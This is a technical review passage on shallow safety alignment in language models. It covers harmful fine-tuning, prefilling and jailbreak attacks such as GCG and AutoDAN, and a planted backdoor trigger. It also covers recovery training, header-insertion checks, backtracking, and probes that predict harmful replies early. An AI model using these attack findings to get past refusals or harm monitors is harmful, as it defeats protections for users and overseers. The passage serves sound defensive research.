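Fine-tuning gives better evidence about natural outputs, because the model writes its whole reply itself. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Before this training, 1.5% of its replies to the test requests were harmful. The rate rose to 22.4% after two gradient steps (each a small adjustment of all the parameters), 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six.

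They then looked at how training had affected each token position. At the start of training, the model assigned very low probabilities to the first few tokens of the harmful answers and much higher probabilities to the later ones. The first few tokens therefore produced the largest gradients, and the model's probabilities changed most at those positions, with little change needed elsewhere.

If so, holding the first tokens in place should preserve the refusals. Qi and colleagues wrote a training objective that does this by multiplying each token's gradient by

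w = 2σ(−βr)

where r is the logarithm of the token's new probability divided by its original one, and β sets how tight the constraint is. At the start of training r is 0 and w is 1, so the token trains normally. Once the token has become about 2.7 times as probable as before, r is 1. With β = 2, the value they used for the second to fifth tokens, w has by then fallen to 0.24. With β = 0.1, the value for everything after the fifth token, it is still 0.95. The first token got a β of 0.5.

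The full attack raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful rate to 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 4.6% under constrained fine-tuning. For Gemma, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. The constraint was less effective against training that planted a secret trigger for harmful behaviour. With the trigger present, it reduced Llama's harmful rate from 90.9% to 10.9%. The constraint usually reduced performance on harmless tasks only slightly, though Llama learned less from a set of school mathematics problems, reaching 37.4% correct compared with 41.7% under ordinary fine-tuning.

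This is stronger evidence than prefilling that the first tokens matter. The model could learn the harmful answers almost without constraint at later positions, yet its own replies stayed safe because they still opened as refusals. The constraint has a narrow use as a defence, because a company that fine-tunes models for its customers can impose it, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

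### Why training changes the opening most

Write h for a harmful answer to a request x, h₁ for its first token and h_rest for everything after that. The probability that the model π produces this answer is

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h_rest | x, h₁)

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability that it starts one multiplied by the probability that it continues after starting. Training can make this product small by reducing either factor. Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.7 and then continues with probability 0.95, which gives a product of 0.67. If training lowers only the first factor, to 0.001, the product falls to about 0.001 and the model looks safe in ordinary tests. But if someone supplies the first token of a harmful answer, the model still continues with probability 0.95.

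The factorisation shows that this shortcut exists, and Qi and colleagues suggest that models learn it because of their training data. People who write example replies do not start giving harmful instructions and then refuse halfway. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalised for its own replies, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it has hardly any harmful beginnings to learn from.

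Young turns this into a theorem. Training reduces expected harm by following its gradient, which records how a small change in each parameter would change that expectation. The gradient splits into one term per position:

∇E[harm] = Σₜ E[ Cov( pₜ , ∇ log P(token t | prefix) ) ]

Here ∇ log P, the score function, is the direction in parameter space that makes a token more probable. The covariance is over the possible next tokens, and the outer average is over prefixes the model generates. If some next tokens make harm more likely than others, the covariance pushes training towards the safer ones. The covariance is zero when every possible next token leaves pₜ the same. This is always the case past the harm horizon, so positions there contribute exactly zero to the gradient.

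In the earlier example, whose numbers are invented, the first sentence takes a third of the runs to a 0.90 probability of harm and the rest to 0. If we treat that sentence as a single choice, with one parameter that sets the log-odds of the bad option, the covariance is ⅓ × ⅔ × 0.90 = 0.20. If one later choice, with its own parameter, then determines whether the runs at 0.90 end in harm, the covariance there is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. Only a third of the runs reach that later choice, so it contributes 0.03.

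At first, both terms push the model towards safety. But once training has cut the probability of the bad opening to one in a thousand, the later choice contributes only 0.00009. Almost no training signal remains at that choice, even though the outcome is still undecided there.

This second cause of a weak signal may matter more in practice than the exact zero, which occurs only when the outcome is already determined. After forty harmful tokens, 43% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies still ended safely. Unless each of those prefixes already made a safe or harmful ending certain, later tokens could still have affected the result. The model had few chances to learn from such text.

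Young's proofs assume a fixed and known harm score, and the paper contains no experiments. Because a language model uses the same parameters at every position, training the first token also shifts the probabilities of later ones. Young proves that past the horizon these side effects are unrelated to harm, and therefore predicts that a chat model will differ somewhat from its base model late in a harmful answer but will be no more likely to start refusing there. The late KL divergence of 0.5 that Bach and colleagues measured is consistent with the predicted difference between the models. Testing the prediction about refusals requires comparing how often the two models start refusing when they continue the same harmful text, which Young leaves to others.

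### Two rival accounts

Lyu and colleagues start from how the base model predicts text rather than from harm. They call a model autoregressively consistent if, for any ε > 0, it gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε after enough tokens of a reply. Supervised training raises the logit of each correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If the base model gives a refusal's first token a probability of 0.02 and a token in the middle 0.99, the increases are proportional to 0.98 and 0.01. Training on complete refusals therefore mainly changes the probabilities of their opening tokens.

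The paper proves this for supervised fine-tuning and for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse replies. The proof also covers repeated training steps if the steps are small enough.

Lyu and colleagues tested the assumption on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. As expected, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but it levelled off around 0.5. They describe this as support for a soft version of the assumption, though it falls far short of the strict version. The paper's key bound limits how strongly the probabilities respond to training, by keeping a squared norm below 2ε. With ε = 0.5, the bound equals 1, which every probability distribution satisfies anyway. A training push of 0.5 is weaker than one of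 0.98, but it should still be enough to change a lot.

On this account, models tend to continue whatever is already under way, so inserting harmful text should lead to more of it anywhere in a reply, not just at the start. Lyu and colleagues tested this by cutting off refusals at random points, inserting a short piece of a harmful answer, and letting the model continue. More than 75% of the results were harmful for both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma 2 9B. In the version of Llama with extra refusal training, 25 harmful tokens led to harm at nearly the same rate whether they followed part of a refusal (76.6%) or came first (75.3%).

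So openings matter because a reply normally takes its direction there, not because the first position has any special power. A model that has begun to refuse will nearly always continue unless someone intervenes. The model would rarely write these insertions itself, so they do not show that refusals are unstable in ordinary use.

Bach and colleagues give a third explanation, incomplete learning. In their account, the training signal weakens over the course of the reply because later tokens depend on longer contexts and influence fewer subsequent predictions. Safety training therefore ends before it has fully changed the model's behavior at later positions.

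Their evidence for unfinished learning is base-favoured tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. In harmful contexts, they counted about 45 of these at the start of replies and 35 after the fifteenth token, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation and formatting. This evidence is weak because both models' probabilities add up to 1, so wherever the models differ, some tokens must be more probable under the base model. The counts are also highest at the start, where training has changed the model most. And the base model was Llama 3.1 while the chat model was Llama 3, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with safety training.

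In a second experiment, Bach and colleagues changed how Llama 3.1 8B generated text. They lowered the logit of each token that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, in proportion to the gap between the two. The success rate of four-token prefills fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on general ability tests moved by less than two points. The differences between the chat model and its base evidently contain enough information to stop a harmful answer when amplified. The experiment doesn't settle whether Young is right that late differences are unrelated to harm, because after a four-token prefill the penalty acts from the fifth token on, where safety training still has a sizeable effect. It also doesn't test whether a fading training signal produced the pattern.

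Under all three accounts, training should change openings most, so we can't use the KL measurements to tell which is right. The accounts do imply different remedies. If Young is right, more training towards the same objective won't help, because the objective does not reward changes to the later tokens. On Bach and colleagues' account, the training is only unfinished, and extra training pressure in the right places would complete it. Lyu and colleagues would train models to break off harmful text wherever it occurs, which extends Qi and colleagues' proposal to train on refusals that follow a harmful beginning.

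The preference data used in training may add to the effect. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut the replies in 80,000 preference pairs to their first 40% and trained a reward model, which learns to score replies, on the shortened versions. It did better than one trained on the full replies. Models trained with DPO on shortened replies also matched or beat those trained on complete ones. The difference between a preferred reply and a rejected one thus tends to appear early. However, the data recorded general preferences rather than judgements of harm, and 40% of a long reply is far more than a few tokens.

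Models that make their decision later in the output help to compare the accounts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes models trained to write an assessment, then a token that states their decision, then the reply. The KL divergence between the versions with and without safety training was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision token and faded afterwards. If the training signal weakened with distance from the start, the peak should have stayed at the first tokens. Young's theory predicts a peak where the outcome is decided. The consistency account is also compatible with this peak, since the decision is the one token that the preceding text leaves open. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the replies became safer or less safe, depending on the new decision.

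## Whether a harmful beginning can still be turned back

After forty tokens of a harmful answer, 57% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies ended up harmful. That figure depends on the model and the sampling method as well as the tokens, and changing either the model or the sampling method can change it greatly.

Qi and colleagues changed the model. Each of their safety-recovery examples joins a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. One begins "Step 1: Gather phosphorus I cannot fulfill your request." The training objective is

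minimise α × E[−log π(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] + (1 − α) × E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

The first term makes the refusal more probable after the harmful beginning. The second trains the model to keep giving its original answers y′ to harmless requests x′. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2 and used 256 harmful examples. They set k to 0 half of the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise drew it uniformly from 1 to 100.

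This training cut the rate of harmful replies from 42.1% to 2.8% after a five-token prefill, and from 57.0% to 4.5% after a forty-token prefill. It reduced general usefulness only slightly, with the win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. It also increased the KL divergence from the base model at positions deep in the harmful answers, where ordinary safety training had left the model almost unchanged.

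### Inserting a second header

A harmful beginning can also be turned back without retraining. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) does this with the assistant header, the few template tokens that open the assistant's turn. Every 100 tokens or so, the software copies the unfinished conversation, adds a second header to the copy, and lets the model continue the copy for up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software returns the refusal and stops the original reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original reply continues.

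To test this on long prefixes, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests, and its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then prefilled other models with the beginnings of these answers. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B after 500 harmful tokens, as a range over four benchmarks. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words.

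| Method | Refusals after 500 harmful tokens | False refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0% to 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its reply was harmful | 95.0% to 99.2% | 20.6% |
| Second header, model continues | 79.2% to 93.6% | 6.2% |
| Second header, probe decides | 99.7% to 100% | 0.4% |

The false-refusal figures in the last three rows count only false alarms from the added check, not the refusals Gemma makes anyway.

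Unmodified Gemma almost never refused. The test covered only the next 50 tokens, so some refusals may have come later, but under ordinary sampling most of these outcomes were probably close to determined. They could still be reversed, because adding a header made the model refuse in most cases.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues think the header works because refusals in safety training come directly after it, so the model's tendency to refuse is strongest there. Another possible reason is that the header ends the old reply and opens a new one, so the model no longer has a half-finished harmful answer to continue. This fits the consistency account of Lyu and colleagues. The experiments don't separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, the method needs a model that would refuse the request in the first place, and it worked less well on a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training.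 With Claude Sonnet 4, the refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 harmful tokens, and the header brought it back above 95% even after 500.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden states for harmful and harmless conversations overlap right after the prompt. As the reply gets longer, the states at an inserted header separate into two clear groups, while those at the latest ordinary token stay mixed. This makes sense because several hundred tokens of a harmful answer are easier to recognize as harmful than a disguised request.

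The probe version uses this signal directly. The researchers took 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, inserted a header every 25 tokens up to token 500, and fitted a logistic regression to the hidden states at those headers. It classified more than 99.5% of validation examples correctly. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds because it reuses computations from the reply in progress. On seven ordinary benchmarks, including mathematics and coding, the false alarm rate with Gemma ranged from 0% to 1.8%.

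These results are very good, but the probe mostly detects harm that is already in the text. They do not show that the model would have turned back by itself, because the software stops the generation. All the harmful prefixes in the test also came from one fine-tuned GPT model, so they may be more alike than harmful text from other models.

### Later training, for better or worse

Further training can also undo recovery. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma on harmless instructions, and after 50 steps its refusal rate at 100 harmful tokens fell from 90% to 10%. The header probe still detected over 99% after 1,000 steps, so the information about harm was still in the hidden states.

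*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that ten safety examples were enough to reverse the damage from fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones, bringing the attack success rate to 0%. Starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also reduced the rate, from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. The paper concludes that the model had kept its safety-relevant representations and lost only the link from them to a refusal. The effect of the opening phrase is weak evidence for this, because such phrases make even base models safe, but the probe signal that survived fine-tuning is better evidence.

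### How deep the newer methods reach

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained models without examples of recovery. Their method, Staged-Competence, is a form of DPO that orders pairs of safe and unsafe replies from easy to hard. A pair counts as easy if the untrained model's answer resembles the safe reply more than the unsafe one. Training runs in three stages, each starting with its easiest pairs. Ordinary DPO penalises drift from a fixed reference model, whereas Staged-Competence uses the model from the previous stage as the reference for the next.

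They measured depth with the suppression of each token in an unsafe reply:

δ(t) = log π_before(yₜ) − log π_after(yₜ)

Between positions 20 and 100, training with standard DPO made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, compared with about 8,000 times for Staged-Competence. These figures correspond to mean suppression of 3.3 and 9.0, averaged over three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters.

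Attack success after prefilling fell too, though by much less than those factors might suggest:

| Model | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 34.2% | 15.3% |

Suppression measures how unlikely one particular harmful text has become. The model may still continue in other harmful words, so a suppression of 9 doesn't mean that it will turn back. Total suppression over the reply grew about threefold, slightly more than the 2.7-fold rise at positions 20 to 100, so the method strengthened suppression throughout the reply rather than shifting it towards later tokens. Kumar and colleagues started from models whose safety training others had deliberately removed. The original releases already rarely gave harmful replies, so the method had little room to improve them. False refusals on XSTest stayed near zero.

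*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) changes both the model and the sampling. It keeps the original model and adds a twin trained with Qi and colleagues' recovery recipe and settings. A small classifier sorts requests into three groups. The system refuses clearly harmful requests and sends apparently harmless ones to the twin. For uncertain requests, it compares the two models' next-token probabilities at every step, mixing them if they are similar and taking the twin's most probable token if they differ a lot.

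With harmful prefills of 10 to 40 tokens, attacks on the full system succeeded less than 6% of the time, compared with 68.5% to 81.5% for undefended Llama 3 8B. Most of this protection came from the recovery training. When Fang and colleagues sent every request to the twin alone, only 0.6% of the prefilling attacks succeeded, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% for the full system. The other parts of the system helped against different attacks, such as one that hides the request inside nested stories, which succeeded 6.6% of the time against the twin alone and never against the full system.

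*ShallowDefend* uses reinforcement learning to train models that state a decision before they reply, rewarding each decision that matches the known nature of the conversation. Across five sets of multi-message attacks, this training raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B. It also increased refusals of harmless requests on XSTest, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

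The researchers also tested how firmly the decision fixes the reply by sampling twelve outputs for each of 104 harmful requests under a range of settings. In Llama with the new format but no training, a decision to refuse nearly determined the outcome, since practically none of those outputs went on to do harm. A decision to comply was less binding, and about two thirds of the few outputs that made one were harmful. After training, the models never sampled a decision to comply, and even when the researchers forced one, most replies stayed safe.

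Later tokens could still overturn a decision to refuse. The researchers forced a refusal and then prefilled the first tokens of a harmful reply. In the untrained models, a few of these tokens removed most of the protection. Trained Llama resisted short prefills well and longer ones progressively less, but trained Qwen did little better than untrained Qwen on long prefills.

### Prefixes unlike the training examples

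One objection to recovery training is that its tests resemble the training. Qi and colleagues trained on up to 100 tokens of harmful answers and tested on 5 to 40. The model may have learned to detect an abrupt mismatch between a request and a prefilled beginning, rather than to turn back from harm in general.

The evidence that recovery training generalizes is mixed. After 500 harmful tokens, five times the longest prefix in Qi and colleagues' recipe, recovery-trained Gemma still refused about half of the time, while unmodified Gemma hardly ever did. The training also helped against some prompt attacks. It cut the success rate of GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes the model start by agreeing, from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench requests. But it had no visible effect on AutoDAN, which evolves fluent jailbreak prompts. AutoDAN succeeded on 92% of requests with the original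 Gemma and 94% with the recovery-trained one, a difference of one request out of 50.

Lyu and colleagues respond to the objection by training on a wider range of cases. They insert harmful snippets at several random places in a refusal, find the insertion that the current model is most likely to continue harmfully, and train the model to resume refusing from there. This made models more robust to such insertions, but the test again resembled the training.

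Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, interfere with the hidden states instead. Earlier research had found a single direction in those states that goes with refusing. If r̂ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, then

h′ = h − r̂(r̂·h)

removes it from a hidden state h, and the model tends to comply. The researchers fine-tuned models to refuse while they removed the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, so the models had to learn to refuse without relying on it. Attack success fell by about 95% across six attacks and four model families. Their training data also included harmful prefixes of 20 to 25 tokens, so the results on prefilling are open to the same objection. The results on rewritten prompts are more informative, because no such prompts appeared in training.

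The objection also largely does not apply to Staged-Competence, since its training contains no refusals that follow a harmful beginning. Its gains after prefilling are smaller than those of recovery training, but they are better evidence of general learning.

### Models that write in no fixed order

All of these models generate the first tokens of a reply first, but diffusion language models don't have to. A reply starts as a row of blanks, and at each step the model predicts a token for every blank. The software makes some of those predictions permanent and leaves the rest for later steps, so it may fill the fortieth position before the first. The equivalent of a prefix is therefore a partly filled reply, which can have gaps anywhere.

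Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, studied two such models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B. Before the first step, they placed a phrase of compliance ("Sure, here are the following steps:") or of refusal at different points in a 128-token reply. These are the percentages of harmful replies to StrongREJECT requests:

| Model and phrase | No phrase | Phrase at 1% | At 25% | At 75% |
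|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, safety-trained, compliance | 1.3% | 93.9% | 51.1% | 29.7% |
| Dream, safety-trained, compliance | 1.9% | 74.1% | 20.5% | 5.1% |
| LLaDA base, refusal | 86.3% | 7.7% | 35.1% | 41.9% |
| Dream base, refusal | 66.5% | 10.9% | 35.8% | 60.4% |

The phrase was present from the first step in every case, so the differences along each row come from position alone. A phrase near the start of the reply had by far the largest effect. This may be partly because a phrase at 75% leaves only about thirty tokens for the steps it introduces. In LLaDA, however, even a phrase at 75% changed many outcomes.

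To isolate the effect of timing, Wang and colleagues made a refusal word permanent at a chosen step whenever it was the model's top prediction for some blank. In the base models, doing this in the earliest steps lowered the rate of harmful replies, but most of the benefit was gone by about step 8. The test doesn't fully support their conclusion that early steps matter most, because it changed nothing when no blank had a refusal word as its top prediction. If such predictions become rarer as the reply fills up, later interventions would look weaker because fewer of them took place.

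They also tracked refusal words through normal generation. In 98% of LLaDA's harmful replies and 96% of Dream's, a refusal word was the top prediction for one of the first 16 positions at some step. One became permanent in only 4% and 2% of those replies, compared with 98% and 100% of safe replies. In LLaDA, a refusal word also stayed the top prediction for about 21 consecutive steps in safe replies, compared with 7 in harmful ones. So in most harmful replies, a refusal seems to have come up but been replaced by other words before it became permanent.

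The interpretation of this result depends on the list of refusal words. Dream's list includes "sorry" and "refuse", but also "really", "important" and "information". The researchers removed words that were common in replies to harmless requests, but those requests were all programming problems, and replies to them would rarely contain words like these. Some of the signals in harmful replies may therefore have been unrelated to refusal.

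If real refusals get lost in this way, making them permanent sooner should help. Wang and colleagues changed only the sampling rule. Their software makes the most likely refusal word permanent when refusal words hold enough probability, and clearly more than compliance words, for three early steps in a row. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, harmful replies fell from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream, with almost no change in accuracy on mathematics problems. Changing the sampling rule alone therefore changed some outcomes, but most of LLaDA's harmful replies remained. *A2D* (2025) instead changes the model, using safety training designed for any order of filling and any step.

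### Taking text back

A refusal in the middle of a reply leaves the harmful beginning in place. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to withdraw that beginning by writing a special reset token and then starting again. The discarded text stays in the prefix, where it may help the model write a safer second attempt, but the software deletes it from the reply the user receives.

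In the first of two training stages, the model sees unsafe beginnings followed by a reset and a safe reply. It learns only from the reset onwards, so that the unsafe text doesn't become more likely. The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), with pairs that reward useful resets and penalise needless ones. After the first stage alone, Llama 3 8B reset in only 0.2% of its replies to 1,033 harmful requests. After the second, it reset in 49.9%. Unsafe replies fell to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model that had the same training without resets.

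The models reset far more times than there were unsafe replies to prevent. The researchers attribute some of these resets to false alarms on safe beginnings. A model that can always reset may also learn to begin less carefully. In one of their examples, the model writes "Sure," and immediately resets. On these requests, users waited about a second longer for the first usable word, but the models almost never reset in tests unrelated to safety.

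Later versions of backtracking discard less text. In *Backtracking for Safety* (2025), the model marks only the offending passage and writes a replacement. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model names the type of violation and gives the number of tokens to delete, so it doesn't have to repeat the passage.

Deleting text helps only if nobody has read it. Many chat services show each word as the model writes it, so a reader could screenshot a harmful recipe even if it were deleted after two seconds. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that their method, too, can let some harmful tokens through before it stops a reply. With a check every 100 tokens, that could be a whole paragraph. To keep withdrawn passages from ever reaching the reader, a service would have to hold back the text for as long as the model can still reset. In Zhang, Chi and colleagues'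 design, that means until the reply is complete.

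## Predicting harm from the prompt and the first tokens

If a service could predict before the first word, or a few words in, whether a reply would turn out harmful, it would not need to hold text back. So early, there is little or no reply to judge, so a predictor has to use the model's hidden states or its next-token probabilities. Several groups report good accuracy with both. But much of that accuracy could come from distinguishing risky prompts from harmless ones, which is easier than predicting which replies to a risky prompt will be harmful.

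### Before the first token

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on the prompt alone. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B answers a two-option question about osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone, by writing a short explanation and then its answer, "B". A reader can guess the answer once the explanation mentions bone reabsorption. Ashok and May asked whether a probe could predict it from the hidden states before the model writes anything.

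The probe uses the last prompt token's hidden state after layer 18 of 32. Its accuracy varied a lot between datasets, so it makes a prediction only when its confidence is high.

They set the confidence threshold on a separate set of validation prompts, choosing the lowest value at which at least 90% of the predictions made with at least that confidence were right. Suppose the probe is right on nine validation prompts where its confidence is 0.78 or more, wrong on two at 0.74 and 0.70, and right on one at 0.60. The threshold would be 0.74, where 9 of 10 predictions are right, because lower thresholds give only 9 of 11 or 10 of 12. For a new prompt, the system uses the probe's prediction if its confidence is at least 0.74, and otherwise lets the model write its reply.

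Ashok and May present this as conformal prediction, a way of adding error guarantees to any classifier. The standard version, which works differently, gives each of n validation prompts a score of 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true label. For an error rate α, the threshold is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the lowest. For a new prompt, the method outputs every label that scores no higher than the threshold.

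With 19 validation prompts and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th score. Suppose this score is 0.6. If the probe gives refusal a probability of 0.8, the output is "refuse" alone. If it gives refusal 0.55, both labels pass and the output is "refuse or comply". The output will include the true label for at least 90% of new prompts if the new and validation prompts are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source.

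That guarantee is an average over all prompts, and a prediction with both labels always counts as correct. If 60% of prompts get both labels, a quarter of the single-label predictions could be wrong and a 90% guarantee would still hold. Ashok and May's rule targets the accuracy of confident predictions, which is more useful, but the standard guarantee doesn't apply to it. On one of their tasks, accuracy fell to 84% against a target of 90%. An attacker can also break exchangeability by writing prompts unlike those in the validation set.

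The probes confidently predicted whether the model would refuse or comply on 83% of prompts in WildJailbreak, a set of malicious and harmless requests, and over 90% of those predictions were right. The researchers had instructed the model to refuse malicious requests and comply with the rest, so the probes may mostly have detected whether a request looked malicious. For questions with no known answer, the probes were confident on 15% of prompts in one dataset and 44% in another. They also predicted some failures to follow a required format and, for about 4% of prompts, whether the model would be confident in its answer. On 27 text classification datasets, skipping the written explanation whenever the probe was confident reduced computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

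In its NeurIPS version, *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that a warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%. This reduction is relative, so the rate could have fallen from 50% to 4.5% or from 5% to 0.45%. The figure also doesn't measure how many harmless requests the system blocks.

The probes did little better than chance at predicting whether the model would answer a question incorrectly. Ashok and May suggest that predicting errors would take knowledge the model lacks. By the same reasoning, a probe might predict that a model will give dangerous instructions but not whether the instructions would work. The probes also did slightly worse on longer outputs, with a correlation of about −0.06. They improved with model size, from 3 to 70 billion parameters.

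### Harmful intent across the layers

A prompt passes through every layer before the model writes anything, so researchers can also look for the layer at which signs of harm appear. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) studied four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each layer, they found the direction that best separates the last-token hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts, then measured how closely each prompt's state aligned with it, on a scale from −1 to 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful prompts stayed near zero for about eight layers and then rose steadily to 0.4 or more, while harmless prompts showed no steady rise. The signal typically appeared around layer 7 for jailbreaks and around layer 19 for prompts about social stereotypes.

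A tiny classifier used seven features of this curve, such as where the rise begins and how steady it is. With OLMo2 7B, it reached an average F1 of 89.3% over eight benchmarks, compared with 87.8% for the best of four guard models (separate models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe). With the other three language models, it averaged 84.7% to 86.3%. The paper also says that the method beat every guard on WildJailbreak with all four language models, but its results show this only for OLMo2. The method adds about three millionths of the computation the model needs to read the prompt.

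These labels describe prompts, so a request that the model always refuses still counts as harmful. The rise takes place across layers at a single token, not over the course of the text. Mohammad and Bayazıt explain their success on jailbreaks by saying that the harmful intent in such prompts emerges gradually. But at the last token, even the earliest layers can draw on the whole prompt. The curve shows how a model represents a request, but not when the reply becomes determined.

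In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), Dong and colleagues also found signs of later output in early hidden states, which they describe as planning. That term may fit when the model answers a question the same way in every run. It fits the surrogacy request less well, because the state at the end of that prompt can contain a 40% tendency to comply but not a plan to comply in a particular run.

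### After the first token

Two runs of the same prompt can differ from the first generated token onwards. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the hidden states just after that token to predict whether the finished reply will be harmful. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B answer prompts from five safety benchmarks and kept only the replies on which three judge models agreed. This gives cleaner labels but removes borderline replies, which are probably the hardest to predict.

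The hidden states ForeSight uses contain 92,160 numbers in total. For each layer, it fits a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero and keeps the numbers with the largest weights. It then groups numbers that rise and fall together across the training prompts and replaces each group with its average. A small neural network turns the remaining 648 numbers into a probability of harm in less than a hundredth of a millisecond.

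The baselines included guard models and general-purpose judges that read the prompt and the first ten tokens of the reply, a small text classifier trained on those ten tokens, and three methods that use the model's hidden states or logits. ForeSight had the best F1 in nine of ten combinations of model and benchmark.

However, the test sets are small. On the HarmEval benchmark with Llama, the published percentages correspond to 86 replies, of which 34 were harmful. ForeSight classified 68 of the 86 correctly and the best judge 65, while always predicting "safe" would have scored 52. With Qwen, the same benchmark's figures fit only a test set of 94 replies with a single harmful one. ForeSight caught it and raised one false alarm, while the small text classifier missed it. Each made one mistake, so both were 98.9% accurate. But F1, averaged here over the harmful and safe classes, was 83.1% for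 ForeSight and 49.7% for the text classifier, a 33-point gap that depends on one reply.

When the researchers trained ForeSight on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, its average F1 was 42% to 59% with Llama and 59% to 72% with Qwen. It still outperformed the rival methods given the same training.

Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that the first token adds information, because their classifier did worse on the state at the end of the prompt. But they had trained it on states after the first token, and the model may encode the same information differently at the two positions. Training a separate classifier for each position would make the comparison fairer.

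### A risk estimate from the first ten tokens

In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) predict the outcome probability pₜ after the first 5 to 15 tokens, rather than a yes or no. For the training targets, they estimate pₜ by sampling 16 continuations of each prefix at a temperature of 1.0. Each continuation stops after 512 tokens, so the estimate leaves out any harm that would appear later.

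ProbGuard is a language model fine-tuned from a Qwen3 model with 8, 4 or 0.6 billion parameters. It reads the prompt and the monitored model's 50 most probable tokens at each generated position. It converts these tokens to vectors and averages the vectors at each position, weighted by probability. If the monitored model wrote "Here" but "I" was almost as likely, the average reflects both. ProbGuard needs the monitored model's output probabilities but not its hidden states, so the same ProbGuard can monitor different models.

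The training loss is

−[C̃ log Ĉ + (1 − C̃) log(1 − Ĉ)]

where C̃ is the share of unsafe continuations and Ĉ is ProbGuard's prediction. Averaged over the sampling noise in C̃, this loss is lowest when Ĉ equals the true probability. Sixteen continuations give a noisy estimate for any one prefix, but the noise largely cancels out over many.

After ten tokens of Qwen3 8B's replies to prompts from the PKU dataset, ProbGuard's mean squared error (Brier score) was 0.014, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points. The best of thirteen baselines scored 0.115. ProbGuard was also better calibrated. When a well-calibrated predictor gives a group of prefixes a 30% risk, about 30% of their continuations are unsafe. ProbGuard's average gap between predicted and estimated risk was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 9.8 for the same baseline.

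Most baselines judge existing text, which puts them at a disadvantage here. The linear probes on hidden states had errors of 0.43 to 0.62, while always predicting 50% gives an error of at most 0.25. Those probes were evidently unsuited to the task, so the comparison is weak evidence about how much information hidden states contain.

ProbGuard's choice of target seems to matter more than its unusual input. A version that read only the sampled tokens had errors of 0.016, 0.029 and 0.006 on replies from three models, against 0.014, 0.023 and 0.004 for the full version. Reading twenty tokens of the reply instead of five reduced the error only from 0.0174 to 0.0157.

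One of the paper's checks also gives an idea of how undetermined the outcomes still were. Huang and colleagues compared their 16-continuation estimates with estimates from 128 continuations, and the typical difference was 0.071. If the 16 were among the 128, the expected squared difference is

pₜ(1 − pₜ) × (1/16 − 1/128)

so the average value of pₜ(1 − pₜ) after ten tokens was about 0.09. A prefix with a 10% chance of harm has this value. The same average would arise if about a third of the outcomes were at even odds and the rest were already determined. Either way, ten tokens had not determined every outcome.

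Huang and colleagues then used ProbGuard to decide after ten tokens whether to stop a reply. Averaged over six jailbreak attacks on Qwen3 8B, this reduced the attacks' success rate from 53.8% to 0.8% on AdvBench requests and from 37.8% to 0.7% on HarmBench requests. Llama Guard 3, the best baseline overall, reduced it to 3.7% and 1.2%. All of these requests were harmful, so a monitor that stopped every reply would have reduced the rate to 0%. The largest ProbGuard model takes 36 seconds to process 1,000 prefixes, and the smallest takes 13.

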